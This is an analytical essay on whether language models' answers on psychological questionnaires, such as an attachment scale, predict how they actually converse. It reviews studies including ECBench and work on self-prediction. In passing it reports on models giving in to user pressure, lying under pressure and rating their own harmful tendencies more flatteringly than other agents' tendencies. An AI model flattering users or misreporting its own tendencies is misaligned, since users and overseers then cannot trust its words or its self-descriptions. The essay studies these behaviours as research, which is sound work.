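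The two properties predict different scores on the ECR-R. A model that denies all inner life would score high on avoidance, while a model that chooses flattering answers would score low. The low avoidance scores in Zhou and colleagues' study fit the second property better. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, was near the low end of the component and had the lowest scores for both anxiety and avoidance. However, Zhou and colleagues had forbidden models to mention being an AI, which probably made them less likely to deny inner life.

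The study doesn't show how much of a model's anxiety score comes from the component, because its main analysis used only the first factor of each questionnaire and so left out the second factor of the ECR-R. The component also leaves more than half of the variation between models unexplained. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) draw a stronger conclusion in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, as the title suggests. Plisiecki and colleagues' figures support a more limited conclusion, that a difference between two models on one questionnaire is weak evidence of a difference in the trait the questionnaire is named after.

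### The model or the character?

Even if a score doesn't come from a simple habit, it may belong to a character the model is portraying. Zhou and colleagues' persona prompts moved ECR-R scores almost to the ends of the scale. However, the prompt for a fearful character mentioned avoiding close relationships, fear of rejection and distrust of others. The model was rating statements about those same things, so it mainly had to match the items to the description. The results show that models understand the questionnaire, but reveal little about where their default scores come from.

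Plisiecki and colleagues' three prompts are more informative about models' default answers because none of them described an attachment style. One was a neutral prompt that left open who was answering. Compared with that prompt, answers varied between models about 61% less when the models were asked to answer as a typical human, and about 20% more when they were asked to answer as themselves. Models seem to share an idea of what a typical person would say and to differ mainly in how they apply the statements to themselves.

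The ECR-R item "It helps to turn to my romantic partner in times of need" shows this especially clearly. The variance between models was almost 13 times as large under the neutral prompt as when they simulated a human, one of the 20 largest ratios among more than 1,300 items. The models probably understood the statement, since they agreed on the typical human answer. They differed over whether to claim the experience, and declining to claim it raises the avoidance score.

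If the default score described the model itself, the models should rank in much the same order whether the prompt leaves their identity open or asks them to answer as themselves. Plisiecki and colleagues compared the two rankings using a combined score that gave more weight to items like the one about turning to a partner, and found a correlation of .48. Some differences between models therefore persist when the prompt changes, but a model's rank depends heavily on who it is answering as. Comparing the two prompts on the ECR-R alone would test attachment scores better than repeating one prompt ten times, and the released data should make this possible.

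The product through which a model is used may also affect its answers. Fedorinina and colleagues compared seven models in ordinary chat apps and through direct access for programmers. The models reported less hostility and aggression when accessed directly. Apps add hidden instructions and often a memory of earlier chats, either of which could change the answers. But the researchers also used a different prompt in each setting, so the comparison can't show that the apps caused the difference. One prompt asked for the first answer that came to mind, and the other asked for an accurate answer that matched the respondent's state.

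### Do chatbots come to resemble their users?

If chatbots adapt to their users, a score could reflect a particular relationship. Fedorinina and colleagues' pilot study seems to support this. Across 40 scales, the correlation between each of the 15 users' scores and those of their own chatbot ranged from .44 to .88 and averaged about .73, which the researchers describe as substantial correspondence.

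These correlations would be high even if the chatbots hadn't adapted at all. Each correlation compares 40 scores from one person with 40 scores from one chatbot, and nearly everyone scores higher on some scales than on others. For example, most people and most models score higher on openness than on physical symptoms of distress. The invented scores below, from 0 to 100, show the effect with four scales and a chatbot that gives every user the same answers.

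| Scale | Anna | Boris | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 80 | 70 | 75 |
| Extraversion | 60 | 40 | 50 |
| Anxiety | 30 | 45 | 25 |
| Physical symptoms | 10 | 15 | 5 |

The chatbot's scores correlate at over .99 with Anna's and at .91 with Boris's, although Anna is more outgoing and Boris more anxious. The correlations are high because all three score high on openness and low on physical symptoms, so a chatbot that had never interacted with Anna or Boris would show correlations just as high.

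The most direct control is to compare each person with other people's chatbots. With 15 people and 15 chatbots, there are 210 such pairs. If these mismatched pairs also had an average correlation of about .73, the original result would be no evidence of adaptation. If the real pairs were clearly more alike, the difference would indicate how much the chatbots resembled their own users in particular. The comparison should be between chatbots that run on the same model, since people may choose a product that suits them. Fedorinina and colleagues say they are releasing the paired answers, so other researchers could do this without collecting new data.

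A second approach is to take one scale at a time and check whether users who score higher on it have chatbots that also score higher. The study comes closest to this with the Beck Anxiety Inventory, the Beck Depression Inventory and the GAD-7. Each normally gives a single score, so differences in average score between scales can't inflate the correlation. None of the three showed a significant association. This is evidence against strong adaptation, but with 15 pairs only a correlation above about .51 would have been significant. The strongest association, .85, was for a hostility questionnaire with several subscales, where differences in average score between subscales can again inflate the correlation.

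Even if matched pairs were more alike, the chatbot might not have changed its own manner. The prompt told it to answer as a human, and the apps could remember earlier conversations. Each app had the most information about its own user, so the chatbot could have answered partly as that person would. To check, researchers could ask each chatbot to answer once as itself and once as it predicts its user would. If its predictions were accurate, but its own answers were no closer to the user's than those of the same model with its memory switched off, it would have learned about the user without becoming more like them.

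## Do models with different attachment scores converse differently?

An attachment score would be useful if people could use it to predict how a model will talk to them. The most direct test is ECBench, a set of staged conversations that Zhou and colleagues built alongside their ECR-R results. They compared models that had scored as secure or preoccupied, and versions they had prompted to adopt a particular attachment style. The secure and preoccupied models conversed about equally well. Prompts to be dismissing or fearful usually made the conversations worse, but one model gave extremely fearful and avoidant answers on the questionnaire and still conversed as well as before.

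### How ECBench works

ECBench is based on 156 everyday situations: 43 in which someone needs emotional support, 31 in which two people plan something together, 41 conflicts, and 41 in which someone wants advice about dealing with other people. In one conflict, the speaker can't sleep because the other person plays video games until 3 a.m. Each situation has one version for friends and one for couples, which makes 312 opening lines. A language model drafted them and two students revised them.

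Two models then talk to each other. The initiator raises the problem and the responder replies. Each pair also talks with the roles swapped. At every turn, the speaker privately records whether it wants to go on. If it doesn't, it picks one of four reasons: it feels settled, wants to withdraw, fears being hurt further, or finds the conversation stuck. Each conversation lasts at least eight turns and at most twenty.

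Afterwards, the initiator and two judge models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5, rate the conversation from 1 to 5 on eleven metrics. The judges see the transcript without the models' names.

| Rater | Metrics |
|---|---|
| The initiator, about the responder | feeling understood; feeling safe; willingness to continue; satisfaction |
| The judges, about either model | responsiveness; distance; progress on the problem |
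| The judges, about the initiator | clarity about the problem; engagement |
| The judges, about the responder | emotional support; practical solutions |

The overall score is the average of the eleven. Distance counts in reverse, so a high rating means that the model was not distant.

The models play friends or romantic partners and are told not to mention being an AI. Most people use chatbots as assistants, so the results apply more directly to companion apps than to ordinary use. Even in these roles, most models did better as responders than as initiators. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this may be because the models are designed as assistants, which favours answering other people's needs over expressing their own.

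### Four models without a style prompt

Only four of the ten versions in the main test had no prompt describing an attachment style, so only those four provide evidence about whether a model's own score is related to how it converses.

| Model | Label | Anxiety | Avoidance | Distance (high = close) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | secure | 2.2 | 1.1 | 4.74 | 4.03 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | secure | 3.2 | 2.5 | 4.45 | 3.87 |
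| GPT-3.5-turbo | preoccupied | 4.7 | 2.4 | 4.70 | 4.04 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | preoccupied | 4.3 | 3.4 | 4.16 | 3.64 |

The models labelled secure conversed only slightly better than those labelled preoccupied. The two secure models average 3.95 and the two preoccupied ones 3.84, a smaller difference than the 0.40 between the two preoccupied models. GPT-3.5-turbo, which had the highest anxiety score of the 32 models in the study, conversed as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the lowest.

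One reason may be that none of ECBench's eleven metrics measures attachment anxiety. The labels "secure" and "preoccupied" differ only in anxiety, which in conversation might appear as repeated requests for reassurance or alarm at a slow reply. *Attachment in Couples Coping with Cancer* found that patients and partners higher in attachment anxiety expressed more negative emotion in observed conversations. A preoccupied model could even be rated higher on engagement for trying to keep the conversation going. GPT-3.5-turbo scored 4.72 on engagement, above Gemini 2.5 Pro's 4.57.

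Avoidance fits the results better. The four models rank in the same order on avoidance as on the judges' ratings of distance. Gemini 2.5 Pro is lowest on both and Grok 4.1 Fast is highest. This is the study's best evidence that an unprompted score is related to behaviour, but it is weak. Four models would match in order by chance one time in 24, and GPT-3.5-turbo and DeepSeek-V4-Pro differ by only 0.1 on avoidance. The models also differ in many ways besides attachment. For example, Grok 4.1 Fast answers without reasoning first.

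Research on couples suggests that a real link between attachment scores and conversation could easily be too small to detect with four models. In *The Relational Nature of Attachment and Power*, Körner, Overall and colleagues (2025) filmed 138 couples discussing a conflict, and three trained coders rated how far each person withdrew on a scale from 1 to 7. Each extra point of attachment avoidance on a questionnaire went with only 0.08 points more withdrawal, which was barely distinguishable from chance. Women's reports of how much their partners withdrew were more closely tied to the men's avoidance (0.52 points per point of avoidance), so much of what a questionnaire captures may be hard for an outsider to see in a single conversation.

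### Models told to have a style

To test the dismissing and fearful styles, which no model showed on its own, Zhou and colleagues used persona prompts with GPT-3.5-turbo and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, as they had for the ECR-R. They also had GPT-3.5-turbo converse as secure and DeepSeek-V4-Pro as preoccupied, the reverse of their usual labels. These are the overall scores:

| Style in the prompt | GPT-3.5-turbo | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
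|---|---|---|
| None | 4.04 | 3.87 |
| Secure | 4.45 | not in the main test |
| Preoccupied | not in the main test | 4.34 |
| Dismissing | 3.38 | 2.31 |
| Fearful | 4.03 | 2.83 |

The dismissing prompt lowered both models' scores, but it lowered DeepSeek-V4-Pro's much more. With this prompt, DeepSeek did especially badly in conflicts between couples, where the initiators gave it 1.7 out of 5 for making them feel understood. When it was the responder, either model in the conversation first chose to stop after 2.7 turns on average, compared with 4.6 for ordinary DeepSeek. The conversations were still about equally long (8.2 and 8.4 turns) because they had to last at least eight turns.

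The same description of the dismissing style appeared in the prompt for the questionnaire and in the prompt for the conversation. It specifies restricted emotion, self-reliance and little dependence on others, so a model that follows it will report avoidance and also behave coldly. The agreement between score and behaviour therefore shows that the model followed the instruction in both places, but it doesn't show that the questionnaire measures a disposition the model already had.

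Some of the metrics also closely match what the prompt tells the model to do. The judges' definition of distance covers detachment, defensiveness and perfunctory replies, and the engagement metric covers the initiator's openness to comfort and compromise. A model told to keep its distance should do badly on both. Without these two metrics, the dismissing prompt still lowers DeepSeek-V4-Pro's average from 3.77 to 2.40, a drop of 1.37 points, compared with 1.56 when they are included. The remaining metrics include clarity, progress and practical solutions, which a cold speaker could in principle do well on.

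The opening lines add to the circularity. Before each conversation, the initiator rewrote its opening in its own style, and a student checked that the result suited the assigned persona. In one situation, the speaker's partner wants to leave a job to study for the civil service exam, and the speaker asks the partner to promise to pass first time. DeepSeek, in the dismissing persona, replaced this request with the statement "No one can guarantee a first-time pass." This removes the request the conversation was meant to be about, so the initiator's ratings for clarity and engagement partly measure the rewriting. The responder's ratings are less affected, because each responder faced much the same range of openings.

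The higher scores with the other two prompts are no better evidence that security helps. GPT-3.5-turbo gained 0.41 when told to be secure, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained 0.47 when told to be preoccupied. Zhou and colleagues also gave each model a description of the style it already had. Across the two models, ratings rose from 3.44 to 4.07 for progress and from 4.05 to 4.31 for emotional support. Telling a model to care about relationships seems to improve its conversation whether or not the style described is healthy.

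### The fearful model that talked as before

GPT-3.5-turbo's response to the fearful prompt shows a difference between questionnaire answers and conversation more clearly than any other result in the study. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, given the same prompt, is a useful comparison.

| | GPT-3.5-turbo, no style | GPT-3.5-turbo, fearful | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, no style | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, fearful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
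| Anxiety score | 4.7 | 6.6 | 3.2 | 6.6 |
| Avoidance score | 2.4 | 6.3 | 2.5 | 6.8 |
| Distance (high = close) | 4.70 | 4.34 | 4.45 | 2.36 |
| Partner's willingness to continue | 4.08 | 4.40 | 4.04 | 3.12 |
| Natural endings by withdrawal | 18.4% | 17.4% | 19.1% | 63.3% |
| Overall | 4.04 | 4.03 | 3.87 | 2.83 |

The fearful version of GPT-3.5-turbo gave answers that scored near the ECR-R's maximum for discomfort with closeness, but its overall conversation score differed from the ordinary version's by only 0.01. Someone choosing a companion by ECR-R score would pick the ordinary version and get no better conversation.

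A single case is enough to test the general claim that a questionnaire score reliably indicates how well a model converses. If the claim were true, a change of almost four points in avoidance would have to come with some change in quality. The metrics could have registered such a change, since the same prompt lowered DeepSeek-V4-Pro's overall score by more than a point. GPT-3.5-turbo could also converse worse, as it did under the dismissing prompt. Its dismissing and fearful versions both scored 6.3 on avoidance, but their conversations scored 3.38 and 4.03, so the avoidance scores alone could not show which version conversed better.

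The judges did, however, find fearful GPT-3.5-turbo slightly more distant and less engaged than the ordinary version, while its partners felt safer with it and were more willing to continue. These changes cancelled out in the average. The fearful prompt therefore had some effect on the model's manner, including the expected increase in distance, but a much smaller one than would be expected from the questionnaire.

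Zhou and colleagues don't explain why the two models reacted so differently. The fearful description combines insecurity with avoidance, and GPT-3.5-turbo may have expressed the insecurity, which invites sympathy, and left out most of the avoidance. Or it may have returned to its usual helpful manner once somebody needed help. Either explanation would fit the endings, since fear of being hurt accounted for only 0.3% of natural endings with fearful GPT-3.5-turbo as responder, and 0.4% with the ordinary version. *Stable Personas* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026) found something similar with another trait. Seven models told to show strong signs of ADHD reported them just as strongly after 18 turns as after six, but judge models detected fewer of the signs in the conversation as it went on.

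### How far can the ratings be trusted?

People and two judge models rated a sample of conversations from six of the ten versions. The judge models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, ranked the versions in almost the same order, with a concordance of .971 (1 is perfect agreement). The rankings are therefore repeatable, but they could still be wrong if both models share a bias. GPT-5 might also have favoured the versions that came from OpenAI, its own developer. It scored all six versions higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 did, but the margin was no larger for the two GPT versions than for the other four.

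Judge models can be reasonably good at this kind of task. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, had experts and models rate 200 conversations in which one person supported another. The models agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another. But the experts agreed much more on whether someone had given unsolicited advice than on whether someone had demonstrated understanding. ECBench's ratings for practical solutions should therefore be more reliable than its ratings for responsiveness.

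The initiators and the judges disagreed about whether the models were better as friends or as romantic partners. The initiators rated friends higher, while the judges rated partners higher on the metrics specific to each role. Zhou and colleagues suggest that outsiders see the quality of the replies, while participants are influenced by what they expect from the relationship. The two groups also answered different questions, since only the initiators rated safety and satisfaction. Either way, the raters don't agree on a single "companionship quality", and averaging eleven metrics hides this disagreement.

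Four volunteers then rated 192 of the conversations, 32 for each of six versions.

| Version | Style | Human raters | Judge models | Conversations as initiator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | secure, no prompt | 4.11 | 4.47 | 14 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | preoccupied, no prompt | 3.95 | 4.11 | 16 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | told to be preoccupied | 3.93 | 4.63 | 27 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | told to be fearful | 3.91 | 4.11 | 3 |
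| GPT-3.5-turbo | told to be secure | 3.76 | 4.32 | 7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | told to be dismissing | 3.39 | 3.04 | 28 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude from these ratings that secure models can provide better companionship and that dismissing models undermine it. The ratings support the claim about dismissing models better than the claim about secure ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, but the version told to be secure came fifth, below the fearful version of the same model. The two secure versions average about 3.94, as do the two preoccupied ones. The sample also left out unprompted GPT-3.5-turbo, the preoccupied model that had equalled Gemini 2.5 Pro in the main test.

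Human raters as well as the judge models ranked dismissing DeepSeek last, so the harm from that prompt is probably not an artifact of the judge models. The size of the effect is less certain. The human raters put it 0.72 below Gemini 2.5 Pro, about half the gap that the judges found. It was also the initiator in 28 of its 32 conversations, and most models do worse in that role. In the four conversations where it was the responder, the human raters found it hardly distant at all. Four conversations are too few to show that the judges were wrong, but the human ratings provide very little evidence that it is cold as a responder.

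### Models as partners, and two people

All of these conversations were with another model, which may be easier to get along with than a person. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared simulated customers with real ones and found that 49% of GPT-4o's turns as a customer were polite, compared with 15% of real customers' turns. The simulated customers were also less accusatory. If simulated friends and partners are equally mild, the conflicts in ECBench are gentler than real ones, and its results may understate how differently models react to anger.

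The size of this problem depends on which model plays the person. In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, Xindi Huang (2026) found that real users who replied to a chatbot objected more often after it had challenged their position (20.5%) than after it had endorsed it (8.2%). One simulated user objected equally often in both cases, while three others came close to the human pattern. *CompanionBench* (2026), another test of AI companions, addresses this by training its simulated user on real users' messages. It also bars judge models from rating models in their own family and separates the substance of a reply from its warmth, whereas ECBench's overall score combines the two.

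Zhou and colleagues included only two real users, both graduate students, one of whom had scored as preoccupied on the ECR-R and the other as fearful. Each had 16 conversations, two with each of eight versions, and rated them on the four metrics that the initiators had used. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-3.5-turbo without a prompt tied for first at 4.00, so the secure model again had no advantage. Ordinary DeepSeek-V4-Pro, also secure, got 2.81, slightly less than its fearful version. DeepSeek's dismissing version came last by a wide margin, at 1.38.

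The two students gave fearful GPT-3.5-turbo an average of 3.38, which was 0.62 lower than the ordinary version, so people may notice a change that the models in the main test did not detect. Each average comes from only four conversations, so a single bad one could account for most of the difference.

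## When do a model's statements about itself predict its behaviour?

ECBench compared only four models without a style prompt, too few to show whether a model's answers about itself generally predict what it does. Larger studies have tested this with personality traits, values and habits typical of chatbots. In most of them, a model's description of itself predicted its behaviour weakly or not at all. Answers to questions about one specific action predicted behaviour better, but for some kinds of behaviour only while the questionnaire was still in the conversation. None of these studies used an attachment scale.

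### Broad traits

*Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) describes two premises behind psychologists' use of self-report. The first is that people know themselves fairly well and want their answers to match how they behave. The second is that questionnaire scores predict real behaviour. Long-term studies support the second premise for the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), which predict outcomes such as divorce and success at work. Researchers can't assume either premise for a language model.

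*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) tested the second premise on twelve models. The models filled in questionnaires on the Big Five and on self-regulation, then did tasks adapted from psychology experiments. In one, they chose how many cards to turn over when some carried penalties. In another, which measured sycophancy (giving in to other people's opinions), they answered a moral dilemma, saw a user's opposing view and answered again. Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% ran in the same direction as in people (chance alone would give 50%). The largest Qwen model did clearly better than chance, but most of the others did not.

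The questionnaire answers were still orderly. Han and colleagues compared six small models before and after post-training and found that it made most of the trait scores more stable and linked them to one another much as in people. A coherent profile is therefore no evidence that the model behaves accordingly. Models given a persona prompt to be agreeable also rated themselves as much more agreeable but were hardly any more likely to give in to the user. The fearful version of GPT-3.5-turbo in ECBench showed a similar gap between self-ratings and behaviour, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro's conversations were cold under the dismissing prompt, so a persona can change behaviour too.

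Song and colleagues came closer than the card game to how people usually use chatbots. They used 104 real questions and dilemmas that people had put to chatbots, online forums or an advice column, each with five possible replies. In earlier research, 681 people had rated how similar the replies were to their own thinking, and these ratings were compared with their questionnaire scores to link particular replies to particular values and traits. Song and colleagues calculated how likely each of eight open models was to produce each reply, ranked ten values and the Big Five traits by these probabilities, and compared the rankings with those from questionnaires.

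Two questionnaires on the same subject produced similar rankings, with average correlations of .74 for values and .77 for traits. The average correlations between the questionnaires and the replies were only .11 to .31. The figures for traits are rough, because a ranking of five traits changes a lot when two of them swap places. Still, the replies were somewhat related to what the questionnaires measure, since people's questionnaire scores helped predict which replies they identified with. Because the replies were written in advance, the method shows which of them a model leans towards, not what it would write freely.

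Song and colleagues also found that models' questionnaire answers look consistent partly because the wording reveals the trait being measured. They rewrote the items to describe concrete behaviour, so that "is talkative", for example, became a description of someone who keeps going after others have run out of things to say. The trait an item belonged to explained 49% of the variation in a model's answers to the original Big Five items, but 24% for the rewritten ones. The drop was smaller and less certain for questionnaires about values. Many of the ECR-R's anxiety items contain the words "worry" or "afraid", so models' answers to them may be consistent partly for the same reason.

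### A questionnaire written for models

Human traits may be the wrong categories for describing chatbots. Contreras tested this explanation with the 300 items written for models, which 25 models answered 30 times each. A factor analysis of the answers produced five traits.

- Responsiveness is adapting to the user and engaging with them.
- Deference is keeping to the request and withholding judgement.
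- Guardedness is caution and a readiness to refuse.
- Boldness is giving original and opinionated answers.
- Verbosity is adding disclaimers, preambles and offers of further help.

The scores were very reliable, with an internal consistency of .93 or higher for each trait.

To see how the models behaved, Contreras wrote 20 everyday messages and sent each one to every model five times, which produced 2,500 replies. A group of 151 people rated 300 of the replies on the five traits. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro served as judges, and each rated every reply except those from its own developer's models. The table shows the correlations between the three sources across the 25 models.

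| Trait | Self-report and people | Self-report and judge models | People and judge models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | .18 | .53 | .59 |
| Deference | −.10 | .14 | .25 |
| Guardedness | −.14 | −.11 | .63 |
| Boldness | .10 | −.11 | .55 |
| Verbosity | .40 | .20 | .53 |
| Average | .09 | .13 | .51 |

People and judge models agreed fairly well, so the models did differ in ways that accurate self-descriptions could have matched, but their self-descriptions hardly matched these differences. With 25 models, the correlation for any single trait is uncertain by about .4 in either direction, but the average across traits is more precise, with a 95% confidence interval from −.07 to .18. Contreras estimates that a perfect self-description could have reached correlations of .55 to .78 despite disagreement among the human raters, so that disagreement doesn't explain the result.

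The gap between models' self-descriptions and people's ratings is clearest for guardedness, the trait observers agreed on most. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as about two standard deviations less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, but people rated it almost two standard deviations more guarded.

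Verbosity is a partial exception. Its correlation of .40 is about 70% of the highest value possible given the ratings. But self-reported verbosity hardly predicted how many words a model wrote (.12) and was more closely related to how often the model offered further help (.35). Guardedness was also easy to see, so visibility alone may not explain why models described their verbosity more accurately.

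These results make it hard to attribute the gap between models' self-descriptions and their behaviour to the use of human categories. They don't show whether models describe themselves inaccurately in general or only on questionnaires. A rating task may put a model in the role of a survey respondent, as Contreras acknowledges, and the model may behave differently as an assistant.

### Why judge models are not enough

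Responsiveness is the closest of the five traits to a relationship style. Models' self-reported responsiveness correlated at .53 with judge models' ratings but at only .18 with people's ratings. Relying on judge models alone would have been more misleading for this trait than for the other four, because it would have suggested that models describe their own responsiveness fairly well.

One possible explanation for the agreement between self-reports and judge models' ratings is that post-training gives models a shared idea of how a helpful assistant sounds. A model could use that idea when it describes itself, and a judge model could use it when it rates replies, while people might care about something else. Length, formatting and exclamation marks, which researchers usually control for, don't explain the agreement. After Contreras adjusted for them, the correlation was .67, higher than before.

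The evidence for a shared bias is only suggestive. If all three measures reflected a single quality, such as how responsive a model really is, the correlation between self-reports and people's ratings should be at least the product of the other two correlations, about .3. The observed .18 is lower, but with 25 models this could be due to chance. The difference between .53 and .18 was statistically significant (p = .04), but would not have been after correcting for testing five traits.

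A possible bias of this kind is a good reason not to rely on judge models alone to check a model's stated relationship style. If a model scores as secure on the ECR-R and judge models rate its replies as warm and close, both results could come from the same learned idea of a good reply, while a lonely person might find the replies formulaic. Adding more judge models wouldn't reveal the problem if they all share that idea. People need to rate at least some of the conversations, especially when the question is how a model comes across to them.

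### Describing itself or describing assistants?

A model can also predict its own behaviour correctly without knowing anything particular about itself. If most assistants give in when a user insists, a model that says it would do so may just be describing assistants in general. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested this with twelve models and nine evaluations of behaviour such as sycophancy, demographic bias and lying under pressure.

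They first measured how often each model behaved in a certain way under different conditions. For sycophancy, they recorded how often it abandoned a correct answer under pressure in different academic subjects. They then asked each model to predict its own rates and those of "capable AI agents in general". The table shows how well each kind of prediction matched the model's behaviour across conditions.

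| Basis for the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, from a general description | .04 |
| The model's answer about itself, after seeing the exact test items | .24 |
| The model's answer about AI agents in general, after seeing the items | .28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, after seeing the items | .35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | .53 |

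A model's predictions improved when it saw the test items, but not when it was asked about itself. Other models' answers about themselves even predicted its behaviour slightly better than its own answers did. This is partly because models often behave alike. For instance, they do badly on the same subjects, so little of any one model's behaviour is specific to it. But models' predictions about themselves were also weak on the evaluations where the models differed most.

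The one clear effect of asking in the first person was to make the answers more flattering. On average, models predicted rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Blandfort and Pawar found that newer and larger models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, were better at predicting how assistants behave but not clearly better at identifying which tendencies were their own.

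This suggests a simple control for attachment scales. Researchers could ask a model to answer the ECR-R once for itself and once for a capable AI assistant in general. If the two scores were the same, researchers would learn little about that particular model from its score for itself. If the model rated itself as much more secure, the same flattering tendency could explain the difference.

### Questions about a specific action

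Even in people, broad traits predict particular actions poorly, with correlations that rarely exceed .20. A person's intention to do a specific thing is a much better predictor of whether they do it, with a correlation of about .47. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports these figures and therefore examines whether earlier studies asked models the wrong kind of question.

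Their questions follow the Theory of Planned Behavior, in which a person's attitude, sense of social pressure and sense of control shape an intention, and the intention leads to an action. Each item specifies an action, its target, the context and the time. For example, an item asks whether the respondent intends to turn over cards carefully when making risky decisions in this card game, where a broader item might ask whether it is a cautious person.

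Eleven models answered such questions and did four tasks. Two of the tasks, the card game and the sycophancy test, came from the earlier study. The honesty task measured whether a model's confidence in its factual answers was justified and stayed consistent when it reviewed them. In the implicit bias task, the model matched words with social groups, and the researchers checked whether its matches followed stereotypes. They repeated each task under 27 combinations of temperature, random seed and system prompt. Each questionnaire covered one of two policies, such as relying on one's own judgement or deferring when uncertain, and the researchers scored behaviour by how well it fitted that policy.

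In one version, the task followed the questionnaire in the same conversation. In the other, the model did the task in a new conversation with no record of its answers. The prompts never told the models to act consistently with what they had said.

| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | .67 | .53 |
| Sycophancy | .47 | −.07 |
| Risk-taking | .22 | .12 |
| Implicit bias | −.59 | −.66 |

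When the questionnaire and the task shared a conversation, specific questions predicted behaviour much better than the Big Five did. Their average correlation with behaviour on the first three tasks was .40, similar to the figure for people, while the best correlations for the Big Five were .06 or .07. Across separate conversations, the correlation for specific questions disappeared for sycophancy and became weak for risk-taking.

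The averages also hide large differences between models. When Kocielnik and colleagues combined the tasks, only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B still had a clearly positive link between self-reports and behaviour across separate conversations. The high figure for honesty comes mostly from these two and a large Qwen model, which all had correlations above .85. Seven of the other models had correlations of .15 or less.

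These correlations compare a model with itself under different settings and policies. Researchers mostly use attachment scores to compare one model with another, and the study has less evidence about such comparisons. Models that reported stronger intentions did not generally behave more in line with them, and only risk-taking showed a statistically clear link. Neuroticism, a broad trait, predicted behaviour better between models than within them, with higher-scoring models taking fewer risks. With only eleven models and several traits tested, the neuroticism result could easily be due to chance.

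### Common cause and priming

A model's answer can match its later behaviour for two reasons. One is that training shaped both. For example, a model rewarded for expressing doubt when it is unsure might both endorse doing so and do it. The answer doesn't influence the behaviour, so the match should persist in a new conversation.

The other is priming, when text earlier in a conversation influences what the model generates next. If a model has just said it will rely on its own judgement, that statement is still in its context when a user disagrees, which makes a reply consistent with it more likely. A new conversation doesn't contain the statement, so the effect disappears.

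The sycophancy results suggest priming. The models almost never gave in to an opposing opinion after answering questions about independent judgement, but they gave in 43% of the time after questions about deferring when uncertain, and 55% of the time in a new conversation. Their stated intentions correlated moderately across the two versions of the study (.59), but their behaviour did not (−.02). A researcher who tested everything in one conversation could have concluded that a model resists pressure when it usually doesn't.

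Even the Big Five questionnaire, which never mentions deferring to anyone in the task, had a large effect. Models that filled it in first gave in only 17% of the time. So having a questionnaire in the conversation can change the behaviour that researchers want to predict. The study doesn't show whether the questions or the model's own answers caused this effect. Researchers could test this by keeping the questions and replacing the answers with different ones before the task begins.

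A common cause of statements and behaviour is more plausible for honesty, at least in the few models where the link stayed strong in a new conversation. Implicit bias is harder to interpret because the models' stereotyped associations hardly changed between conversations but correlated negatively with their stated intentions. Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that safety training taught the models to endorse fairness without removing associations learned earlier. The statements and the behaviour would then come from different parts of training.

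The scoring may also have produced much of that negative correlation. Suppose a model always follows stereotypes and always endorses the fair policy more strongly than the quick, intuitive one. It gets a low behaviour score when asked about the fair policy and a high one when asked about the intuitive policy. The correlation is then negative even though neither its intentions nor its bias changed. When compared directly, changes in intention and changes in bias were only weakly linked (.16). The result is still good evidence that what the models endorse differs from what they do, but not that stronger intentions go with more bias.

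Training can also change what a model says about itself without changing what it does. *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report* (2026) proposes that training restricts first-person claims of distress, loss of control or personal flaws, although the model can still readily produce the same content when it answers as a simulated person. If so, training could lower a model's attachment anxiety score by discouraging it from saying it worries, without changing how it responds to a user who pulls away.

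### What this suggests for attachment scales

A model's ECR-R score is probably a weak predictor of how supportive it will be in a new conversation. This is an inference, because no study seems to have repeated these tests with the ECR-R. The ECR-R's questions are about relationships in general, and answers to broad questions have mostly not predicted what models do. Supportive conversation also depends heavily on context, since a good reply to a grieving user differs from a good reply to an angry one. In that respect it resembles sycophancy more than implicit bias.

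Broad scales are meant to predict average behaviour over many situations, not a single reply, so the card game and the sycophancy test are limited tests of them. Contreras offers stronger evidence against them, because its human ratings covered replies to 20 different messages and still had almost no relation to the models' self-descriptions. But 20 messages, none of them written to test attachment, can't settle whether a relationship scale predicts behaviour.

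Specific items may predict a model's behaviour better. The table shows an avoidance item from the ECR-R, rewritten along the lines of the Theory of Planned Behavior.

| | Broad item | Specific item |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "I am nervous when partners get too close to me." | "If a user says they are lonely tonight and asks me to stay, I intend to keep talking and ask how they are." |
| Directed at | partners in general | a user who says they are lonely |
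| Action | none, only a feeling | keeping the conversation going and asking a question |
| Context | closeness of any kind | a request to stay |
| Time | unspecified | the next reply |

Researchers can test the specific item directly, without settling what nervousness would mean for a model. They would ask the question in one conversation, send the lonely user's message in another, and compare the reply with what the model said it would do. They should repeat this with different wordings of the message, because a match on only one wording is little evidence of a tendency. Asking the model what a capable assistant in general would do would help show whether its original answer is about itself in particular.

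The rewritten item also measures less than the original. A model that doesn't intend to keep talking to a lonely user may plan to suggest that the user call a friend, which could be the more caring reply and needn't show discomfort with closeness. The model's plan for a lonely user doesn't show how it would treat a user who criticises it or ignores its advice. A useful scale would need many such items, and its score would summarise stated plans for particular situations, not attachment avoidance as psychologists define it.

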